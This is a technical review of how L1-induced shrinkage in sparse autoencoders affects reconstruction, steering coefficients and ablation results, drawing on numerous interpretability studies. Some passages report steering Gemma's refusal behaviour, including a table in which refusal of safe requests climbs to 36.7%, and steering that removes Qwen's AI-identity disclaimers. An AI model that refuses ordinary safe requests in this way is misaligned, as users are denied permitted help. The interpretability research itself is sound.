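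The correction removed the shrinkage but produced only a small part of the Gated SAE's gain. This is the best available evidence that underestimated magnitudes are not the main problem with L1-trained SAEs, at least for reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues attribute most of the gain to better encoder and decoder directions.

Another of their experiments points more towards the encoder. They replaced the encoders with an iterative search that chose both the latents and their magnitudes on each token. The best L1 dictionary then did about as well as the best Gated one. That L1 dictionary came from an SAE with about 99 active latents per token, compared with about 20 for the best Gated SAE, so a weak sparsity penalty seems to have done little harm to the L1 decoder. The Gated dictionaries were still slightly better at most levels of sparsity.

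Rescaling the latents of an existing L1-trained SAE should therefore give better numbers on the same latents. It won't fix an encoder that picks the wrong latents or a decoder direction that mixes two concepts.

### Restoring the length of the reconstruction

If reconstructions harm the model because they are too short, lengthening them should help. Gurnee tried this in 2024 with L1-trained SAEs on GPT-2 small. He had noticed that replacing the residual stream x with an SAE's reconstruction changed the model's next-token probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as replacing it with a random vector at the same distance from x. He measured the change with KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions. Shrinkage was an obvious possible cause, so he ran two controls.

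In one experiment, he kept the direction of x and shortened it to the length of the reconstruction. The predictions hardly changed. In the other, he stretched the reconstruction to the length of x, which made the excess damage slightly worse.

The second result is less surprising given that even an unbiased reconstruction should be shorter than x, so stretching it to the full length of x overshoots. If an SAE without shrinkage misses 35% of the squared length of x, stretching its reconstruction raises the squared error from 35% to 39%. Dividing the reconstruction by γ would have been a fairer correction.

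Gurnee's controls support the claim that the reconstruction's overall length doesn't cause the excess damage, but not his broader conclusion that shrinkage doesn't cause it. Stretching, like dividing by γ, leaves weak latents too weak relative to strong ones. This changes the direction of the reconstruction, which neither control addresses. A token-by-token refit would address it, but he did not run one.

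He also tested SAEs on the outputs of attention, the component that moves information between tokens. The damage was 0.9 to 1.7 times that of a random vector, and the change in length accounted for more of it here, though this varied by layer. This fits the prediction that normalisation corrects less of the shrinkage in a single component's output.

The excess damage may be partly an artefact. Gurnee suggested that real activations might occupy only some dimensions, in which case much of a random vector's length would lie in directions that have little effect on the model. Engels and colleagues cite two follow-up studies in which the excess disappeared with a different random baseline. This would make SAE errors less strange, but it doesn't affect the finding that length alone does little harm in the residual stream.

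SAEs trained without an L1 penalty can also make a model's predictions much worse. When Gao and colleagues replaced part of GPT-4's residual stream with the output of a TopK SAE with 16 million latents, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

### Comparing SAE designs on causal tests

The largest comparison of L1-trained and other SAEs comes from Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests that they ran on more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Their main results are for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. Four of the tests intervene on latents:

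- In spurious correlation removal, a classifier learns from biased data in which, for example, every professor is male and every nurse is female. The researchers set the latents most associated with gender to zero and measure how much better the classifier then tells the professions apart on balanced data.
- In targeted probe perturbation, they train a classifier for each of several categories, ablate the latents most relevant to one category and check that only its classifier gets worse.
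- RAVEL copies latent activations from one prompt to another, say from "Tokyo" to "Paris". Ideally the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language.
- In the unlearning test, they clamp latents related to biology to negative values and check whether the model loses dangerous knowledge of biology but keeps the rest.

L1-trained SAEs scored below every other design on spurious correlation removal, targeted probe perturbation and RAVEL. They did about as well as the others on unlearning.

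Shrinkage could produce this pattern. The two tests based on zero ablation add the error term back, so part of each ablated feature remains. RAVEL drops the error term and inserts activations that are too small. The unlearning test clamps latents to preset values between −25 and −200, which are so large in magnitude that a small error in the original activation hardly matters.

But so could differences in what the latents represent. If an SAE spreads gender over 60 latents, ablating 20 of them leaves most of the concept in place, even if the magnitudes are accurate. Setting a few of them to large negative values may still change the model's behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues make the same point in explaining why they chose zero ablation as the stricter test.

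Differences among the other designs show how much the learned latents matter. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn nested dictionaries from coarse to fine, did best on spurious correlation removal, targeted probe perturbation and RAVEL, even though they reconstructed x less accurately than TopK SAEs. Shrinkage can't explain why they beat TopK SAEs on these evaluations, because neither design has an L1 penalty.

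Some of the scores may also be unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) built synthetic versions of the two zero-ablation tests, using data whose true features are known. On spurious correlation removal with ten latents ablated, a perfect SAE, with exactly the right directions and activations, scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. On targeted probe perturbation, also with ten latents ablated, scores had almost no correlation with how well the SAEs had recovered the true directions. When he ablated 500 latents in SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, scores on both tests fell during training. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests.

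RAVEL was more reliable, although Chanin could not check it against known features because it needs a real language model. Its overall score barely changed when he repeated the test with different random seeds, and it was one of the few measures that could distinguish between similar SAEs. The poor RAVEL scores of L1-trained SAEs are therefore the most credible part of the comparison. But they are the hardest to attribute to any one latent, because dropping the error term brings in the shortfalls of latents that the test was not meant to change.

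Karvonen and colleagues did not rescale their L1-trained SAEs and rerun the tests. Doing so with the directions frozen, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues did for reconstruction, would distinguish between the two explanations. If shrinkage is responsible, the RAVEL scores should rise towards those of the penalty-free designs.

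## Steering experiments and the size of the coefficient

Researchers who steer a model with an SAE often need coefficients several times larger than any activation they have measured with it. Shrinkage may contribute, because underestimated activations have to be multiplied by more to compensate. But if it were the main cause, SAEs without an L1 penalty would need only multiples close to one, and several experiments suggest they need larger ones.

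### Multiples on Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues clamped Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its maximum activation, and latents for transit infrastructure and addition to five times theirs. When they clamped a latent for code errors to three times its maximum, Claude reported an error in code that had none. At −5 times the maximum, it overlooked a real error.

Shrinkage alone would have to remove two thirds of a latent's peak activation to explain even the threefold multiple. It explains the negative multiple even less well. When a feature is present, clamping an isolated latent to −λ/2 removes the feature completely, because the error term still contributes λ/2 in the latent's direction. If clamping to −5 times the maximum did no more than remove the feature, λ/2 would have to be five times the largest activation the SAE ever produces for that latent.

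Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested steering more systematically in the same model, using 29 latents related to social bias and politics and steering factors from −20 to 20. Claude's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed fairly close to normal between −5 and 5 but fell sharply outside that range. Other answers changed a lot even within the range. For example, raising the factor for an anti-abortion latent from −5 to 5 increased anti-abortion answers by 50%.

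If this factor is also a multiple of the maximum, the tenfold clamp on the Golden Gate Bridge latent was twice the upper limit of the range that left Claude's abilities mostly intact. The coefficient needed therefore depends partly on the goal, since changing some multiple-choice answers takes a smaller coefficient than making a model describe itself as a bridge.

### The same experiments without an L1 penalty

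Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs can serve as a control because they have no L1 penalty. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) reports using them to steer two Gemma-2 models with twelve factors from 0.2 to 20, looking for the factor that best combined on-topic words with fluent text for each latent. Among the paper's examples of successful steering, the best factor was 1.6 for a latent about crime, 4 for one about profiles and 6 for one about activism.

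Arad and colleagues multiply the steering factor by the largest activation of any latent on the prompt, not by the steered latent's own maximum. Still, the best steering coefficient was up to six times that activation, and an L1 penalty can't be the reason.

Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026), in *CorrSteer*, tested steering coefficients of roughly natural size, again with JumpReLU SAEs. They looked for latents whose activations correlate with correct answers, and set each coefficient to the latent's mean activation on the samples the model got right. On Gemma-2-2B, steering with the single best latent left the refusal rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, at 46.6%. Steering with one latent in every layer raised it to 73.8%. On a test of social bias, though, the single latent had a small effect, raising accuracy from 59.5% to 62.4%.

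So even when the SAE has no L1 penalty, adding one latent at its usual strength may do very little. The HarmBench result is not conclusive, since a latent can correlate with refusal without causing it, but it shows that a weak effect at a multiple of one is poor evidence of shrinkage.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, compared SAE designs by training 90 SAEs on three models, 18 of each of five designs. One was the standard L1-trained design. The other four put no L1 penalty on the activations they report. Gated SAEs apply an L1 penalty only when deciding which latents are active, while JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs have none at all. (BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents across a batch.) For each concept, they tried six steering multiples, picked the best on five instructions and tested it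 on five others. A language model graded the results from 0 to 2 using the AxBench scoring system, which rewards text that includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently.

The average scores were 0.133 on Gemma-2-2B, 0.171 on Qwen-2.5-3B and 0.142 on Gemma-2-9B. Only a fifth of the SAEs had the standard L1-trained design, the one that causes shrinkage. Even if all of those had scored zero, the other four designs would have averaged at most 0.17, 0.21 and 0.18, so poor steering is common even without shrinkage.

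The scores can't show whether L1-trained SAEs need larger multiples, because trying six multiples and keeping the best already corrects for much of the shrinkage. The selected multiples would be more informative. Wang and colleagues also measured whether more interpretable SAEs steer better. Here too the standard L1-trained design was unremarkable, with a rank correlation of 0.36, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, and −0.20 for Gated SAEs. Each figure comes from only 18 SAEs.

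### The length of the activation vector

A better explanation for large multiples is that a single latent is normally a small part of the activation vector x. The model's next component normalises its input, so the effect of steering depends on the length of the added vector relative to x.

Suppose x is the sum of k perpendicular latents of equal strength. Each latent's strength is then 1/√k times the length of x, so a push half as long as x is √k/2 times the strength of one latent. This is 3.5 times for 50 active latents, 5 times for 100 and 8.7 times for 300. Multiples of a latent's maximum should be lower, because the maximum is usually well above the latent's typical strength. But multiples of this order can arise even when the activations are perfectly accurate.

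Is a push of half the length realistic? Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, chose their coefficients according to the average length of x on their prompts:

| Model | Average length of x | Range of coefficients | Largest push relative to x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1,577 | ±1,000 | 63% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 772 | ±400 | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35 | ±10 | 29% |

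A coefficient of 10 is at the edge of the range on Llama but would be less than 1% of the length of x on Qwen, so raw coefficients can't be used to compare how hard different models are to steer.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used a TopK SAE on Qwen to steer a latent that is most active when the model says it lacks human qualities because it is an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such disclaimers. At a coefficient of +500, the model answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of the samples were fully coherent. At +1,000, the disclaimers disappeared. On Gemma, a coefficient of −200 on a similar latent replaced the disclaimer with a collective "we". The vectors added in these experiments were between 26% and 63% of the average length of x, and the SAEs had no L1 penalty.

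The Qwen result also shows that a large coefficient can do something other than strengthen a feature. Adding more of the disclaimer latent removed the disclaimers. If large coefficients only made up for the SAE's underestimate of the latent's activation, disclaimers should have become more common.

The direction of the push also matters. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared suppressing three Qwen latents together with pushing in random directions that distorted x by the same amount. Suppressing the latents reduced recipes and car-repair instructions to placeholder text in 7 of 72 completions, while the random directions did so in 6 of 2,400. The random directions still reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third. The length of the push seems to cause some general damage, while its direction determines what else changes.

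The same reasoning gives a rough idea of how much shrinkage could have contributed to the tenfold clamp on Claude, though the model's width and the clamp's length both have to be guessed. Suppose x has a length of 64 in the SAE's units, as it would in a model of width 4,096, and the clamp was half as long as x. The latent's reported maximum would then be 3.2. If shrinkage removed the full λ/2 of 2.5, the true maximum would be 5.7, and the clamp would be 5.6 times the true maximum instead of ten times. If the clamp was as long as x, the reported maximum would be 6.4 and the corrected multiple 7.2. In both examples shrinkage noticeably inflates the multiple, but the corrected value is still more than half the reported one.

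### Why some latents need a larger push than others

The length of x is the same for every latent on a given token, so it can't explain why some latents steer well and others barely work. One reason for this difference is that a latent can detect a concept in the text without much affecting what the model writes.

Arad and colleagues measured these two roles separately. They projected each latent's decoder direction onto the model's vocabulary to estimate which words the latent promotes. A latent's input score is high if those same words activate it. Its output score is high if strengthening it makes the model more likely to produce those words after the neutral prompt "In my experience,". Few latents scored highly on both. Input scores were highest in early layers and output scores in later ones.

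One latent in layer 8 responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was close to zero. Steering with a moderate coefficient did nothing useful, and a large coefficient made the model repeat "school" over and over, as though the previous word had been "primary", so the problem was not just that the coefficient was too small. A latent in layer 22 had an output score of 0.81 and an input score of zero, and steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

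Arad and colleagues then tested whether filtering by output score improves results on AxBench. They used Gemma-2-9B with JumpReLU SAEs and chose the best factor for each concept from a range of 0.4 to 100:

| Method | Score at layer 20 | Score at layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, Arad and colleagues' rerun | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
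| LoRA, a form of fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The filtered latents score about three times as high as in the original AxBench results, but some of that gain does not come from filtering. Filtering raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31 compared with Arad and colleagues' own rerun. Wang and colleagues found larger gains with a different filter, which keeps the latents that most change the model's confidence in its next word. This filter at least doubled the average score on each of their three models.

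The output score doesn't completely separate the explanations. Arad and colleagues calculate it at a factor of 10, so a latent that works only at a larger factor would appear to have no influence.

Some latents may also seem ineffective because their labels are wrong. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabelled Gemma Scope latents by matching their activations to the tags on Stack Exchange posts. They also chose a separate clamping value for each latent, from 100 to 575, because they didn't expect one value to suit every latent. This brought AxBench scores close to those of LoRA for several topics they tested. They normally also filtered by output score, but omitting that filter made only a modest difference.

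The coefficient needed to steer with a latent may also depend on how close its decoder direction is to those of other latents. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest coefficient that raised a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. They tested up to 300 latents per layer, using a grid of coefficients up to 20. Latents whose decoder directions had many close neighbours tended to need smaller coefficients. The rank correlation between the required coefficient and the average cosine with the 50 nearest neighbours was −0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and −0.29 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B.

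Khan and colleagues suggest that pushing along one direction also pushes along its neighbours, so a smaller coefficient is enough if those neighbours also promote refusal. In support of this, the neighbours of easily steered latents were 3.4 times as aligned with an average refusal direction as those of latents that were hard to steer.

The geometric measures correlate with the size of the steering coefficient, but much too weakly to predict it. A regression on them explained almost none of the variation in size, and the correlation was weaker on Llama and disappeared near the end of Gemma-2-2B. On Qwen3-8B, the measures did not rank the steerable latents. All of the tests concerned refusal, and the keyword search used to count refusals missed more than 40% of them.

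Khan and colleagues report typical coefficients of 3 to 5, which are probably multiples of a scale they describe for each layer rather than lengths in the units of x. On Gemma-2-2B, a push of length 3 would be only 0.4% of the average length that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured at the same layer, which seems far too little to change the refusal rate. Khan and colleagues give the scale as about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24. With a scale of 75, a coefficient of 3 would be a push of 225, which is more plausible.

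The study used JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs, so shrinkage can't have produced the correlation. In an L1-trained SAE, however, shrinkage could be a confounder. It usually reduces activations less when the active latents have positively overlapping directions, so a latent with many close neighbours might have a more accurate maximum activation and also be easier to steer. Anyone who repeated the study on such an SAE, with steering coefficients set as multiples of the maximum activation, would have to separate the two effects.

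### When shrinkage does change the result

Shrinkage matters most when researchers take a coefficient directly from the SAE's activations and don't tune it afterwards, as in CorrSteer. CorrSteer's published results come from JumpReLU SAEs, so shrinkage doesn't affect them, but the same method would produce coefficients that are too small with an L1-trained SAE.

A constant loss would lower coefficients based on averages by a larger fraction than those based on maxima. If λ/2 is 1 and a feature's true strength peaks at 10 and averages 3 when the feature is present, the reported maximum is 10% too low and the reported average is about 33% too low. Some of CorrSteer's coefficients are small enough for this loss to be serious, such as the coefficient of 0.259 for a Llama latent about neutrality and balance.

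Cho and colleagues also rescaled all of their coefficients for Gemma-2-2B together, which gives an idea of the consequences:

| Scale | Harmful requests refused | Safe requests refused | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.4% | 2.4% | 52.2% |
| 0.5 | 54.6% | 9.5% | 52.3% |
| 1 | 60.4% | 21.9% | 52.0% |
| 1.5 | 60.4% | 36.7% | 51.4% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 6.5% | 49.9% |

If the true activations were 22.5% higher than reported, as in Bal's toy L1 SAE, the method would use a scale of about 0.82 without anyone noticing. By interpolation between the rows, the model would then refuse about 58% of harmful requests instead of 60%. If the SAE had lost half of each activation, the model would refuse about 55%, losing roughly 40% of the improvement. But it would also refuse fewer safe requests, so a smaller coefficient isn't necessarily worse. Real shrinkage would also weaken some latents much more than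 others.

The collapse at a scale of 2 is a reason not to correct for shrinkage by raising every coefficient. A strong latent may need almost no correction, and raising its coefficient could make the model break down.

Underestimated activations can also distort comparisons between latents when researchers steer each one at the same multiple of its maximum. If λ/2 is again 1 and two latents have true peaks of 10 and 2, the SAE's values for them are 9 and 1. Steering at five times those values gives pushes of length 45 and 5, a ratio of nine to one. With accurate maxima, the lengths would be 50 and 10, a ratio of five to one. The weaker latent could therefore look less steerable just because it received a smaller push. Correcting the maxima makes the comparison fairer, but the pushes are still unequal.

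In Anthropic's evaluation, raising the factor from −5 to 5 on the anti-abortion latent increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while doing the same with a latent about immigration increased them by only 3.9%. It's more likely that the immigration latent has little influence on these answers than that shrinkage lowered its peak and so weakened the push. If effects were proportional to the push, the immigration latent would need one 5.5 times as large to match, so shrinkage would have to remove about 82% of its peak and none of the other latent's.

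Arad and colleagues avoid the problem by scaling every latent's steering vector by the same number, the largest activation on the prompt. In an L1-trained SAE that number would be too low, but equally so for every latent. Tuning each latent's coefficient separately also works if the range of values is wide enough. If the search covers only a few multiples, a weak latent in an L1-trained SAE may need a larger one than any tested.

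### A test that would isolate shrinkage

The cleanest test would refit the activation magnitudes of one L1-trained SAE while keeping its encoder and decoder directions fixed, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues did for reconstruction. This would give every latent a new maximum activation without changing its steering direction.

For steering by addition, the first part of the test doesn't require running the model again, because the refit doesn't change the added vector or its effect on the model. Suppose the best coefficient for a latent is 30 and its reported maximum is 5, so the coefficient is 6 times the maximum. If the refit raises the maximum to 6, the same coefficient is 5 times the maximum. The drop in the multiple from 6 to 5 measures the contribution of shrinkage, and the remaining multiple of 5 needs another explanation.

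Researchers have to run the model to find out whether shrinkage changes a study's conclusions. They could set coefficients by the same rule from the original activations and then from the refitted ones, and check whether steering works better or the ranking of latents changes. They should repeat the comparison on a penalty-free SAE as a control.

None of the steering experiments above compares the same latents before and after a refit. Wang and colleagues came closest, but they compared separately trained SAEs, whose decoder directions differ as well as their magnitudes. Their collection includes 18 standard L1-trained SAEs, with six penalty strengths on each of three models, so it could also be used to test whether the corrections grow with the penalty.

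## Ablation experiments and what zeroing a latent leaves behind

Zero ablation is meant to show what a model would do without a latent. If the SAE underestimates the latent's activation, zeroing it removes too little, leaving λ/2 of an isolated feature in the error term. Some published ablations have surprisingly small effects, but in the best-documented case the researchers also tried negative values, and their results suggest the remainder made little difference.

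### The protocol

To ablate latent i, a researcher usually encodes the activation vector x, sets the latent to zero, decodes the result and adds back the error term. This amounts to subtracting f_i d_i from x, the form used in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026).

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) add the error term back when they ablate groups of latents to see how accuracy changes. When they study the effects of single latents, they drop it from both the ablated run and the baseline, so that the two runs differ only in that latent. Shrinkage makes the edit too small in both cases.

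Researchers also choose where in the text to ablate. Hoang and colleagues zero their groups of latents only at the last token of the prompt, while Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, do so at every token except the first.

### Zeroing and negative clamping in Gemma

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from two of Google's Gemma models. For one of them, gemma-2b-it, they trained their own SAE with about 16,000 latents, of which 20 are active on an average token. Their training methods were similar to those of Templeton and colleagues, which implies an L1 penalty, though they don't give its size.

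Their main example is a latent that fires on text about evolution and natural selection, with a maximum activation of 10.88. They chose a multiple-choice question about antibiotic resistance in bats, which the model answered correctly with a probability above 0.99, and clamped the latent wherever it was active:

| Clamped value | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | No noticeable change |
| Down to −5 | Very little change |
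| −10 to −15 | The correct answer starts to lose probability to a wrong one |
| −18 to −20 | The wrong answer has a probability above 0.99 |

Farrell and colleagues conclude that zero ablation is ineffective and that negative values are necessary. Shrinkage predicts something like this, since a clamp at −λ/2 would remove what zeroing leaves behind, but it doesn't fit a clamp as low as −18. For that clamp to only remove the feature, the SAE would have to underestimate the feature by 18, so the true peak would be about 29 rather than the SAE's value of 10.88.

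If Farrell and colleagues also copied the penalty and scaling of Templeton and colleagues, λ/2 is only 2.5. Clamping to −5 would then have removed the whole feature and pushed another 2.5 in the opposite direction, yet it hardly affected the answer. Small changes can be hard to see in a probability above 0.99, but the logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities, also began to move only between clamps of −10 and −15. More likely, the model doesn't need this latent to answer the question, and the large negative clamp works by adding something new.

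The effect may not be specific to biology. In another experiment on gemma-2b-it, Farrell and colleagues used a group of biology latents to decide when to intervene, but pushed along the decoder directions of randomly chosen latents. This produced just as much unlearning. On the second model, gemma-2-2b-it, the same swap made the method much less effective.

The second model's SAE came from Gemma Scope and has no L1 penalty, so that model could have served as a control for shrinkage. But the paper reports only negative clamps for that model, not zeroing. The claim that zeroing is ineffective therefore rests on one latent and one question, in an SAE whose penalty is unknown.

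### The same ablations on three SAE designs

Hoang and colleagues ran one ablation protocol on three SAEs for Gemma-2-2B: a standard L1-trained one, a TopK one and a Matryoshka one. They used four tasks, in which the model had to copy a word from earlier in the prompt, label a list of words, apply a made-up rule or translate a word. For each task and SAE, they selected latents that were active on at least 90% of the examples and zeroed them together, with the error term kept. Accuracy was 100% before the ablation, because they tested only examples that the model got right. This is what remained, with the number of ablated latents in brackets:

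| Task | L1-trained | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 95.7% (5) | 65.1% (5) | 64.3% (4) |
| Labelling | 76.5% (25) | 18.4% (9) | 19.9% (14) |
| Rule | 71.3% (78) | 47.1% (22) | 17.9% (20) |
| Translation | 89.9% (27) | 72.9% (14) | 66.0% (16) |

Ablating latents in the L1-trained SAE did the least damage on every task, even though it usually involved more latents. Shrinkage would produce this pattern. The selection rule may even favour it, because Wright and Sharkey found that frequently active latents needed the largest corrections.

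On the copying task, where both groups had five latents, ablation lowered accuracy by 4.3 points with the L1-trained SAE and 34.9 points with the TopK SAE. If accuracy fell in proportion to the amount removed, shrinkage would have to reduce the L1-trained activations by about 88% to explain the gap. The required shrinkage could be much smaller, since accuracy may change little under partial removal and then drop abruptly as more is removed.

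The random controls suggest that shrinkage explains only part of the gap between the two SAEs. Hoang and colleagues also ablated random latents with frequencies and average activations similar to those of the selected latents. On the copying task, this lowered the score by 1.7 points with the L1-trained SAE and 4.3 with the TopK one. Shrinkage should weaken the random ablations about as much as the targeted ones, but the effects in the two SAEs differ by a factor of 2.5 for the random latents and 8 for the selected ones. The remaining difference probably comes from which latents the selection rule found in each SAE.

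Repeating the ablation with refitted activations for the same L1-trained latents would separate the two causes. Hoang and colleagues did not try this.

### Strong latents with little influence

The effect of an ablation depends on the gradient along the decoder direction as well as on the size of the edit. In an example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. They ranked the latents by how closely their activations were associated with the model's output on this type of task. Zeroing the top latent hardly changed the probability, but zeroing the 23rd raised it to 0.403 with an edit only a quarter as large.

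This case is an illustration chosen after the fact, but it suggests checking a latent's reported activation and the gradient along its direction. Shrinkage affects only the size of the edit, so if the gradient is close to zero, restoring the lost magnitude would add almost nothing to the effect. If the gradient is large and the reported activation is small, shrinkage is worth investigating.

### Latents that never fire

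Bal's audit examines a different failure, in which zeroing the latent that best matches a feature doesn't change the output. He took a toy network with 22 well-represented features and matched each one to the latent with the closest decoder direction. For each feature, he then gave the network inputs containing only that feature, zeroed the matched latent and measured the change in the output. In a deliberately degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 ablations had no effect, compared with 2 in a good SAE. He also tested 83 concepts on an SAE for GPT-2. Only 7 had a sufficiently close match, and zeroing the matched latent had no effect for 1 of those 7.

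In all of these cases, the latent never fired when the feature was present, so the ablation replaced zero with zero. Shrinkage can't be the cause in the two toy SAEs, because both were TopK SAEs. Rescaling wouldn't help either, because any multiple of zero is zero.

Only one of the 17 features had passed the usual test for a good match, a cosine of at least 0.90, although the paper's abstract describes all of them as having passed. For the other 16, the closest latent wasn't very close, so it's less surprising that it didn't activate. When Bal retrained the SAEs with a reproducible set-up, 18 of the 22 features in the degraded SAE passed the test and 3 of those were inert. The good SAE again had 2 inert latents out of 22, both with a cosine above 0.999.

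A latent that is inactive because its feature is weaker than λ/2 would start to fire on inputs where the feature is stronger. Most of Bal's well-matched inert latents would not fire however strong the feature became, because they respond only to the opposite end of the direction.

### Absorption

Absorption can make a latent fire too weakly, or not at all, on some tokens where its feature is present. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (*A is for Absorption*, 2024) found it in every language-model SAE they tested, including L1-trained, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. It occurs when one concept implies another. For example, the word "short" always starts with S, so an SAE can add some of the "starts with S" direction to its latent for "short" and leave the general "starts with S" latent off for that word.

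Absorption provably lowers the L1 penalty. Suppose the general and specific features have perpendicular directions and a strength of 1. With a separate latent for each, the activations on a token with both features add up to 2. If the specific latent absorbs a fraction δ of the general direction, the general latent needs an activation of only 1 − δ, so the sum falls to 2 − δ while the reconstruction stays perfect. The proof allows the specific latent's decoder direction to grow longer than 1. If its length is fixed at 1, full absorption still lowers the penalty, but the sum falls from 2 to 1.41 instead of to 1.

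In one Gemma Scope SAE, the "starts with S" latent did not fire on "short", and the latent for "short" fired instead. The "short" latent's cosine similarity with the "starts with S" direction was only about a fifth of the "starts with S" latent's, but its activation was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction before ablating the latent, the ablation no longer had a significant effect.

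Partial absorption looks even more like shrinkage. In a toy example with a very small L1 penalty, the general latent's activation was 1.00 when its feature appeared alone and 0.22 when the specific feature was also present, although the general feature was equally strong in both cases. Zeroing the latent on a token with both features would remove less than a quarter of the general feature.

The error term can distinguish shrinkage from absorption. Under shrinkage, the error term contains the missing magnitude, and a refit raises the activation. Under absorption, the specific latent carries the missing 0.78, so the reconstruction is already correct and a refit changes nothing. Absorption also makes the activation too low only when the specific feature is present, whereas shrinkage affects the latent on every token where it fires.

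Absorption is a serious confounder in comparisons between SAE designs. L1-trained SAEs had more absorption than any other design in the benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues, so their weak ablation effects in the experiment by Hoang and colleagues could come from absorption as well as shrinkage.

Overlap between features may also lower activations, even without an L1 penalty. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) derives a solution in which the SAE underestimates features that share dimensions with others, and sometimes fails to recover them. If overlap is the cause, a TopK SAE should also underestimate these features.

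### Concepts spread over several latents

Sometimes an SAE has several latents for one concept. Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". Zeroing one latent in such a group leaves the others in place.

A researcher can test whether a concept is spread over several latents by ablating more of the group. If it is, the effect should keep growing as more latents are added, while refitting the first latent should make little difference. This spreading may get worse in larger SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports that, on GPT-2, ablating up to 50 latents was generally less effective at removing a concept in SAEs with more latents. This is fairly weak evidence, because the evaluation used targeted probe perturbation, which Chanin's later work found unreliable.

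### What later layers do

An ablation can also have little effect because it is applied in too late a layer. Chanin and colleagues couldn't measure absorption beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then attention had copied the first-letter information from the word to the last token of the prompt. After that, ablating latents at the word had little effect. If this is the reason for a small effect, ablating the concept in an earlier layer or at the last token should work better, but correcting the magnitude at the original word would not help.

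Later layers might also compensate for the loss. For example, a later component could get the same information from another token and contribute more when the first source disappears. The output might then hardly change even if the ablation removed the entire feature.

A researcher could test for compensation by repeating the ablation with the outputs of all later components held at their original values, which leaves only the edited vector's direct effect on the output. Shrinkage makes both the direct and total effects too small, but compensation reduces only the total effect. A large direct effect with a small total effect would therefore suggest compensation, or at least later components that happen to offset the direct effect. None of the ablation studies above makes this comparison. Farrell and colleagues suggest studying how their interventions affect related latents in later layers,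 but leave it to future work.

### Removing the latent, the refitted latent or the whole direction

To remove more than the reported activation, one can either subtract the refitted activation or subtract (d_i · x) d_i, which removes everything in x that points along d_i.

Suppose that x contains a feature of strength 10 and another of strength 20, that their directions have a cosine of 0.2, and that λ/2 is 1. Each activation then falls by 0.83, so the SAE reports 9.17 and 19.17. The first feature can be removed in three ways, each of which has the same effect as clamping its latent to some value:

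| Intervention | Amount of d_1 removed | Equivalent clamp |
|---|---|---|
| Zero the latent | 9.17 | 0 |
| Remove the refitted activation | 10 | −0.83 |
| Remove the whole direction | 14 | −4.83 |

The refitted activation is exact here, because the directions are correct and x contains nothing else. Removing the whole direction removes an extra 4 that belongs to the second feature. With many active latents, this excess can be larger than the feature itself. If 50 other features of strength 10 each had a cosine of 0.02 with d_1, they would add another 10 to the projection. Removing the direction also changes tokens where the latent is inactive, which zeroing does not. A larger effect from removing the direction is therefore poor evidence that zeroing removed too little.

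How much difference would the refit make? Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, provides a useful scale. He trained several L1-penalised SAEs on the same layer of an image model, starting from different random seeds, and checked whether ablating matching latents had the same effect. At the layer itself, the relative squared difference between two ablations is

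1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between the decoder directions, ρ measures how well the activations match across tokens, and r is the ratio of their sizes. Li counts two ablations as equivalent if this difference, measured at the model's output, is at most 0.25.

Refitting a latent leaves its direction unchanged, so c is 1. If the refit also multiplies every activation by the same factor, ρ is 1 and the difference is (1 − r)². For the 22.5% increase in Bal's toy L1 SAE, r is 1/1.225 and the difference is 0.03. The difference would exceed 0.25 only if shrinkage removed more than half of the activation. Between 12% and 70% of Li's matched pairs passed the test, depending on the model and layer. The choice of random seed may therefore change an ablation more than typical shrinkage does.

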